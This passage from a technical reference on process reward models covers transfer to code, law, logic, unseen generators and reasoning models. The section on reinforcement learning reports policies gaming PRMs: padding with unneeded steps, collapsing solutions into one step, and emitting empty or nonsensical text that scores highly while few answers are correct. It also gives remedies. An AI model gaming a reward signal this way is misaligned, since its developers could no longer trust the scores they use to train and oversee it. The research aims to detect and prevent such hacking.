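With every generator, the PRM trained on mathematics did at least as well as the one trained on code. It did better in eight of the 12 separate comparisons, worse in two and equally well in two. Its gain over voting shrank from 4.7 points with the weakest generator to 1.1 with the reasoning model QwQ.

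This is good evidence that a mathematics PRM can be useful for code, but weaker evidence that training on code has no benefit. The mathematics data came from PRM800K's human labels and Math-Shepherd, and included only labels on which several language models agreed. The code data was annotated automatically, so its labels may have been worse. The base model had also been trained on a great deal of code before either PRM was trained.

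Chen and colleagues looked for features that the PRMs reward in both mathematics and code. They compared solutions by how strongly each one activates the weights of a reference model. The mathematics and code solutions that the PRMs selected had a similarity score of 31.0, compared with 26.8 for unselected solutions. In one example, the PRM gave higher scores to a solution that included a review of its earlier steps. Such rechecking may well be associated with correct programs, but a PRM could reward it without assessing whether the program is correct.

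### From mathematics to law, history and philosophy

Subjects that depend on factual knowledge are a harder test. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. They took about 150 questions from each field and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write the solutions. The table shows how many percentage points weighted voting gained over majority voting with 16 solutions per question. The paper describes the Qwen PRM as trained on PRM800K.

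| Field | Math-Shepherd PRM | Qwen PRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Physics | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Law | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Psychology | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Biology | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Philosophy | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| History | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| All fields except mathematics | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Both PRMs helped in physics and chemistry and did almost nothing in most other fields. One point in a single field corresponds to only one or two questions, so the exact order of the fields means little. But both models show a similar split between fields that rely on calculation and fields that don't.

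Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned a mathematics PRM on solutions from all 14 fields. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled the steps using the correct answer and written definitions of good and bad steps. In a check of 30 questions, the team agreed with 83% of Llama's "all correct" verdicts and 70% of its "flawed" ones. When they repeated the labelling without the answer and definitions, agreement on the solutions in the first group fell to 7%. The resulting model, VersaPRM, gained 7.9% over majority voting in law, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen PRM.

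In *ContextPRM*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM to judge whether each step follows from the one before it. Their PRM reads only the problem, the previous step and the current step, whereas an ordinary PRM reads the whole prefix. They also relabelled VersaPRM's training solutions with GPT-4o mini, using stricter criteria that count irrelevant steps and logical gaps as errors. Of the solutions previously labelled entirely correct, 25% were now labelled as containing an error.

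With weighted voting, ContextPRM improved on majority voting by an average of 6.5% in the nine MMLU-Pro fields furthest from mathematics, compared with 2.2% for VersaPRM and 0.5% for PRMs trained only on mathematics. With best-of-N, ContextPRM's gain was 6.3%.

The new input format and the new labels worked well only in combination. Either change alone improved on VersaPRM by only about 0.5% in these fields, probably because the labels describe transitions between two steps, so a model has to look at those two steps to learn from them. The combination lowered performance by 2.2% in mathematics, where a step often depends on an equation several lines back. In a longer solution to the fraction problem, ContextPRM couldn't compare the last line with the original equation unless the second-to-last line repeated that equation.

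VersaPRM and ContextPRM were trained and tested on different questions from the same 14 fields. The tests therefore measure performance on new problems from a familiar collection, not transfer to unseen subjects, although their developers describe the results as generalisation across domains. *ContextPRM* includes one result closer to real transfer, in which a version trained on a single non-mathematical field beat VersaPRM, which had trained on all 14.

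### From logic to mathematics

PRMs trained outside mathematics can also transfer to it. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, trained PRMs on solutions to logic puzzles with errors in known places. Their program builds a chain of deductions that a symbolic prover has verified. The program then changes one step, confirms that the changed step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and recalculates the rest of the chain as if the changed step were true. Translating both chains into ordinary English gives one correct solution and one flawed one.

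They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on this data and tested it on ProcessBench, which has no logic puzzles. The last two rows of the table show PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested. These PRMs were built on Llama 3.1 and trained on mathematics with Monte Carlo labels.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no training on steps | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
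| Trained on 5,000 logic examples | 18.0 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| Trained on 20,000 logic examples | 21.2 | 21.3 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.6 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 28.4 |

Training on logic raised the average F1 from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still too low for practical use. Chi and Wang call the signal weak but nontrivial. Some of the gain may come from learning to name the first error, since a base model that has never done this scores close to zero for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

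The PRMs trained on mathematics score well above the one trained on logic on GSM8K and MATH, but not on the Olympiad sets, where training on 20,000 logic examples worked about as well as training on Monte Carlo labels for mathematics. One possible reason is that the logic labels are exact, whereas Monte Carlo labels are least reliable on hard problems. However, all the Olympiad scores are low, so they are better evidence that the older PRMs are weak than that training on logic transfers well.

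The same paper also tests transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to logic. Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven sets of logic and language-inference tasks, and different models chose among them. The base model averaged 56.7% accuracy. Two public Qwen models adapted to mathematics averaged 61.0% and 60.1%, close to the 61.5% of the PRM trained on logic.

### Why reports of transfer disagree

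Some of these papers report that PRMs trained on mathematics transfer well, and others report that they hardly transfer at all. The table compares the papers' results for these models.

| Source | Test subject | Method | Compared with | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightman and colleagues | AP Chemistry | Best-of-100 | Majority voting | 8.3 |
| Lightman and colleagues | AP Physics | Best-of-100 | Majority voting | 4.5 |
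| Chen and colleagues | Code, weakest generator | Best-of-N | Majority voting | 4.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | Code, QwQ | Best-of-N | Majority voting | 1.1 |
| Chi and Wang | Logic and inference | Best-of-8 | Base model as scorer | 3.4 to 4.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 13 fields of MMLU-Pro | Weighted voting | Majority voting | 0.4 to 0.7 |

How answers were chosen explains little of the disagreement. Weighted voting limits how far a PRM can change the result, because the number of votes for each answer still counts. But the Qwen PRM gained 4.8 points in mathematics with the same method, so good scores from the PRM could have produced a larger gain.

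The baseline matters more. For code, voting was only one to three points better than a single solution, perhaps because two correct programs seldom look alike. On the hard MATH problems in the easy-to-hard study, voting raised the small generator's accuracy from 7% to 19%. A PRM therefore has a weaker baseline to beat in code. The logic result has no voting baseline, and the base model may be a poor scorer.

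The choice of generator can't explain the weak results on MMLU-Pro. In the code experiment, the PRM helped most with the weakest generator. Zeng and colleagues also used a fairly weak generator, which should have left plenty of mistakes for a good PRM to catch.

The subject itself is the best remaining explanation. Gains appear in physics, chemistry, code and logic, where a reader can check many steps against earlier ones. They nearly vanish in history and philosophy, where a step is more often a claim about the world. For example, a solution to a law question might state that any contract signed by a minor is void, and conclude that a particular minor's contract is void. The conclusion follows from the rule, but the rule is wrong in many places, where such a contract is valid until the minor cancels it, and training on algebra doesn't teach a PRM to notice that.

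PRMs can still be useful in these fields. ContextPRM gained 6.5% with solutions from Zeng and colleagues' generator, so those solutions contained mistakes that a PRM could learn to recognise. The PRMs trained only on mathematics hadn't learned to do so.

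## Testing on solutions from unseen models

A PRM can also fail on familiar problems if an unfamiliar generator writes the solutions. One generator might solve the fraction problem in four short equations, another in one long paragraph, and a third by trying numerators until 14 works. Their mistakes also differ, since the first might expand a bracket wrongly while the third might stop its search too early. If a PRM is trained only on the first generator's solutions, its training data contains few steps or errors like those of the others.

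### Labels tied to the model that continued the solutions

Monte Carlo labels also depend on the model that completes the solutions, because they record how often that model succeeds from each step. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 solutions from a fine-tuned Qwen model and had both that model and a fine-tuned Llama model continue them from every step. The two models produced the same hard label for only 79% of the steps, and they agreed less often on longer solutions.

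Some of this disagreement is due to chance. With eight continuations, a step with a 10% success rate gets the label "correct" 57% of the time, so two runs of the same model would disagree about it 49% of the time. The rest reflects differences between the models, since one may be able to finish a solution that the other can't.

The model that generates a PRM's training data affects how well the PRM works with other generators. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) reports that a PRM trained on data from a weak Mistral model helped a stronger generator less. According to the paper, this is probably because the PRM gives low scores to steps from which the weak model fails to reach the correct answer.

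Labels from a judge model seem to carry over to solutions from unseen models better than Monte Carlo labels do. Yang and colleagues trained two PRMs on the same million or so solution steps from their Qwen generator. One PRM used Monte Carlo labels, and the other used labels from a reasoning model acting as the judge. The table gives best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500.

| Generator | Solutions per problem | Monte Carlo labels | Judge's labels |
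| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen (seen in training) | 8 | 75.2% | 78.6% |
| Qwen (seen in training) | 64 | 76.0% | 78.6% |
| Llama (unseen) | 8 | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| Llama (unseen) | 64 | 43.6% | 51.8% |

Using the judge's labels improved results by about three points with the familiar generator and eight with the unfamiliar one, a Llama model. The Llama model also solves fewer problems, which leaves more room for good selection to help, so its unfamiliar writing may not explain the whole difference.

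### Showing the PRM similar examples

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish question shift, in which the problems are unfamiliar, from step shift, in which the way of solving them is. Their RetrievalPRM looks up similar worked examples each time it scores a step:

1. A small language model converts the problem into an embedding, and a program finds the problems with the closest embeddings in a labelled collection.
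2. The program puts the best matches at the start of the PRM's input, with their solutions and step labels.
3. It searches the solutions to a larger group of similar problems for steps that resemble the one to be scored, and adds those with their labels.
4. The PRM reads all this and predicts a plus or a minus for the step. Its instructions tell it to ignore examples that don't help.

For the flawed fraction solution, the search might return the step "4x = 3(2x − 5), so 4x = 6x − 5", which is marked wrong and contains the same mistake as 5x = 6x − 7. Searching only within similar problems prevents false matches, such as matching a step where p is a prime number to one where p is a probability.

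Zhu and colleagues trained the PRM on PRM800K and let it search both PRM800K and Math-Shepherd. The table gives first-error F1 on ProcessBench for versions trained and tested with different kinds of examples.

| Examples supplied | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Steps | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
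| Problems | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Problems and steps | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

The paper compares its model's score of 65.8 with the 56.5 of an earlier PRM trained on PRM800K. The version without examples scores 59.9, so the examples account for 5.9 of the 9.3-point difference. They helped most on GSM8K, whose problems appear in Math-Shepherd but not in PRM800K, so the search may have made up for this gap in the training data.

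The evidence on step shift is weaker. Giving the PRM similar steps as well as similar problems added only 0.8 points on average over similar problems alone, mostly on Omni-MATH. The ProcessBench solutions come from generators absent from PRM800K, but the results don't separate the effect of new generators from the effect of new problems. The searchable steps also come from older models, so they don't give the PRM examples of a new generator's writing.

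A searchable collection can leak test problems, just as training data can. Unless the team removed the problems that PRM800K shares with ProcessBench, the search could return the test problem itself with labelled solutions. Another weakness, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, is that problems with similar wording may require different mathematics.

### Reasoning models and formatting

Reasoning models write much longer solutions than the models that generated most PRM training data. They try an approach, check it, and often abandon it before they answer. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM could guide such models. At each step, the generator wrote five candidates, and the search kept the one the PRM scored highest. The table compares the accuracy of this search with that of a single unguided solution.

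| Generator | Type | MATH-500, unguided | MATH-500, guided | OlympiadBench, unguided | OlympiadBench, guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Standard | 66% | 68.8% | 30% | 36.4% |
| Mathstral-7B | Standard | 40% | 54.6% | 17% | 24.6% |
| NuminaMath-7B | Standard | 43% | 52.2% | 19% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Standard | 36% | 48.0% | 11% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 74% | 72.8% | 51% | 48.4% |
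| gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning | 72% | 70.0% | 47% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 54% | 49.4% | 24% | 41.5% |

Across all three problem sets, including Minerva Math, the PRM helped the standard models in all 12 comparisons, while the reasoning models did worse with it in eight of nine. In the ninth, the R1 model gained 17.5 points on OlympiadBench, more than any standard model gained on any set. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that PRMs consistently fail to help reasoning models. Most of the reasoning models' losses were only one to three points, so the results are better evidence that the PRM rarely helped them than that it harmed them.

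To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues examined the PRM's hidden state with sparse autoencoders. Each number in the hidden state helps to represent many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the hidden state from a few "features" in a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as fractions. The team trained an autoencoder on each of the PRM's 28 layers, using 800 million tokens written by a standard model and a reasoning model. Each dictionary had 32,768 features, about 60 of which were active at a time.

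They then searched a middle layer for features that respond more to reasoning models' solutions than to standard models' solutions. Each feature's preference score is a/(a + b), where a is its average activity per token on reasoning models' solutions and b is its average on standard models' solutions. They kept features that consistently scored above 0.7, which means they were at least 2.3 times as active on reasoning models' solutions. Of the 50 features that passed, 40 responded to formatting (such as spacing, punctuation and special characters) and 10 responded to mathematical content or phrasing.

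Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the PRM scores these solutions by their style. The 80% figure is weak support for that, because the 50 features are a tiny share of the dictionary and the team selected them for distinguishing two kinds of text. Both kinds contain mathematics, so a feature that responds to algebra would rarely be selected, however much the PRM relied on it. A feature can also be active without affecting the score. Switching off the 40 formatting features and scoring the solutions again would test this directly.

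Their other evidence is that a simple linear formula could predict the PRM's scores from its second layer onwards for steps written by reasoning models, but only in the later layers for steps written by standard models. Scores that can be predicted so early may depend on superficial features, but those features could instead just be correlated with whatever the PRM responds to.

Good results from a sparse autoencoder don't prove that it has found the features the model really uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed at random values. The partly random versions came within 3 to 8% of the trained ones in a test of how well small groups of features identify concepts. Dontsov and colleagues also note that interpreting features is subjective and that they studied only one PRM.

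A more direct test found little sensitivity to style. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, reworded ProcessBench solutions or changed their wordiness without changing the reasoning. The scores of two PRMs, including the one Dontsov and colleagues studied, changed by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. But these solutions came from ordinary generators, so the layout of a reasoning model's output could still affect that PRM's scores.

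### Labelling errors that the generator later repairs

The convention that every step after the first error is wrong also fails for long reasoning. Suppose the generator writes the flawed fraction solution, then checks its answer and recovers. The table shows how three methods would label the steps from the error onwards, assuming the generator usually recovers when it continues from any of them.

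| Step | First-error convention | Monte Carlo, hard label | Yang and colleagues' rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3. 5x = 6x − 7 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 4. x = 7 | Wrong or unlabelled | Right | Wrong |
| 5. But 7/14 is 1/2, so the equation is wrong | Wrong or unlabelled | Right | Right |
| 6. 5x = 6x − 14 | Wrong or unlabelled | Right | Right |
| 7. x = 14 | Wrong or unlabelled | Right | Right |

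Yang and colleagues use two rules to judge steps that come after a mistake. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on the mistake is wrong. Under "error cessation", a step is right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. They gave these rules to OpenAI's o1 to judge steps. Human checkers agreed with 96% of o1's judgements, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* instead uses a judge that reads the reasoning generated after a step and marks the step wrong if that reasoning had to fix a flaw in it. This would correct the Monte Carlo label on step 3.

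The rule for combining step scores also has to change. In a repaired solution, steps 3 and 4 should keep their low scores, so using the product or the minimum would mean rejecting a sound final argument. Yang and colleagues therefore rank solutions by the last step's score.

The first test confirmed that existing PRMs have trouble with repairs, where the generator fixes a mistake made earlier in the solution. All the solutions in this test had correct final answers, but one group contained only correct steps and the other contained repaired mistakes. The table shows how often each PRM accepted the solution.

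| PRM | No errors | Repaired errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The paper's PRM, trained on 1.7 million samples, got 81.6% on MATH-500 when choosing among 64 solutions, and the best public PRM got 77.8%. But the same generator produced both the test solutions and the solutions used to train the paper's PRM, whereas the public PRMs had never trained on that generator's solutions. Some of the lead may therefore come from familiarity with the generator.

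The labels after the first error made a smaller difference. In a separate comparison, dropping them lowered accuracy with 64 solutions from 79.2% to 78.0%, and adding more labeled solutions to make up for the lost labels restored it to 79.2%. On MATH-500, the extra labels mainly reduced the number of labeled solutions needed to reach the same accuracy.

### When the generator learns from the scores

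Reinforcement learning changes the policy that generates solutions while the PRM is in use. The PRM scores the policy's solutions, and training makes high-scoring kinds of solution more common. If the PRM overrates some kind of bad solution, the policy will tend to produce more of it. The solutions therefore become less like those the PRM was trained and tested on, and include more that it overrates.

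In an extreme case, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, with PRM scores as the only reward. The scores rose above 0.9, close to the maximum, while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. A model this small can solve very few AIME problems, so exploiting the PRM was much easier than learning the mathematics. This shows the risk of using PRM scores alone, but it isn't an estimate of what happens in ordinary training.

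How a policy exploits the reward model depends on how the step scores are combined into a reward. If the reward is the share of correct steps, a policy can put its whole solution into one step and score 1/1, as *ScalePRM* (2025) describes. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a policy can increase it by adding unnecessary steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that a policy trained this way learned to write only "thinking" steps and never solve the problem.

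The remedy in *Stop Summation* is to value each step by the lowest score from that point on:

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ)

Suppose the steps of the flawed fraction solution score 0.98, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.60, for a sum of 2.73. Adding three harmless remarks that score 0.90 each would raise the sum to 5.43, above the 3.86 of the correct solution in the first table of this reference. The minimum would stay at 0.20, below the correct solution's 0.95, but using the minimum doesn't help if the PRM overrates every step.

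Gadetsky and colleagues saw a policy learn to write empty or nonsensical responses that a PRM trained on human labels scored highly. This kind of hacking disappeared when they kept the training method but replaced the human labels with ones that followed their unsupervised PRM's pattern. They conclude that the pattern of labels matters more here than the training procedure.

### Updating the PRM during training

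Another remedy is to keep training the PRM on the policy's latest solutions. This is expensive with ordinary step labels, since Monte Carlo labelling takes about ten times as many samples as checking final answers. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid the cost with an implicit PRM, which learns from final answers alone. Their method, PRIME, starts the policy and the PRM from the same language model and then repeats a cycle:

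1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem in a batch.
2. A program checks the final answers, and a filter removes some problems according to how often the policy solved them.
3. The implicit PRM trains on the remaining solutions, with their right-or-wrong answers as labels.
4. The program combines the PRM's rewards for individual tokens with the reward for the final answer.
5. The policy trains on the combined reward, and the next cycle uses the new policy.

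If the policy starts producing a kind of wrong solution that the PRM overrates, the program marks those solutions wrong and the PRM can learn to score them lower. Compared with rewarding final answers alone, PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer samples and improved results on hard mathematics problems by 6.9%. Cui and colleagues report that updating the PRM was essential to these gains.

PRIME needs problems with known answers, and its updates can't penalise bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Its reward for correct final answers limits reward hacking by itself, so the results don't show that the PRM would be safe as the only reward. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) adds that an implicit PRM trains on whole solutions but scores partial ones, a mismatch that may make its step rewards unreliable.

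An updated PRM also needs an independent check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that policies and evaluators can adapt to each other while performance on outside measures stagnates or falls.

### What a fixed test set can predict

A fixed test set such as ProcessBench can identify a PRM that is too inaccurate to use as a reward. It also gives a reasonable idea of how the PRM will perform early in training, provided the policy still writes solutions like those in the set. It is much less informative about solutions that training or search has selected for high PRM scores. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of standard evaluations and proposes searching for bad solutions that a PRM overrates.

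A PRM could be almost perfectly accurate on the test set and still fail as a reward, because the test can miss a rare flaw that the policy later learns to exploit. Suppose one in 10,000 of the policy's solutions exploits such a flaw. A random sample of 3,400 solutions would have a 71% chance of containing none of them. If each round of training multiplied the odds of this kind of solution by 1.5, it would make up about 72% of the policy's output after 25 rounds.

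During training, developers should regularly sample solutions from the current policy, check the final answers and have people read some of the steps. If the PRM's scores rise while accuracy on held-out problems doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the PRM.

### Holding out generators as well as problems

To separate the effect of new problems from that of new solution generators, a developer can hold out some of each and measure first-error F1 on all four combinations of seen and unseen. A generator counts as seen if it wrote any of the training solutions or the continuations used to label them. The scores in the table are made up.

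| | Seen generators | Unseen generators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Seen problems** | 76 (new solutions to training problems) | 68 (familiar problems, unfamiliar writing) |
| **Unseen problems** | 71 (unfamiliar problems, familiar writing) | 56 (both unfamiliar) |

In this example, the PRM's score drops five points with new problems alone, eight with new generators alone, and 20 with both. The combined drop is seven points more than the sum of the separate drops, so the PRM performs especially poorly when both are unfamiliar. Small test sets can't establish this reliably. If each cell has a standard error of three points and the errors are independent, the seven-point excess has a standard error of six.

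The comparison between seen and unseen generators is fair only if little else differs. Both sets of generators should solve the same problems, and the same people should label the solutions under the same rules. It also helps to choose generators of similar ability, because a stronger one may make subtler mistakes. At least one unseen generator should come from a different model family than the seen ones, and one should be a reasoning model if the PRM will have to score solutions from such models.

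Best-of-N is harder to use here because its accuracy also depends on how many problems each generator can solve.

Yang, He and colleagues ran one test that belongs in the bottom right cell. A small DeepSeek reasoning model, which had not written their PRM's training solutions, solved the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For each problem they kept ten solutions, at most two of them correct, so a random choice would succeed no more than 20% of the time. Their PRM picked a correct solution for 16 problems and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B for 11. Splitting the solutions into steps differently changed each result by one problem. The five-problem lead is encouraging for their labelling rules, but 30 problems are too few to measure it precisely.

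Developers who use a PRM in reinforcement learning need a third column for the current policy, and they have to fill it with new solutions as training continues.
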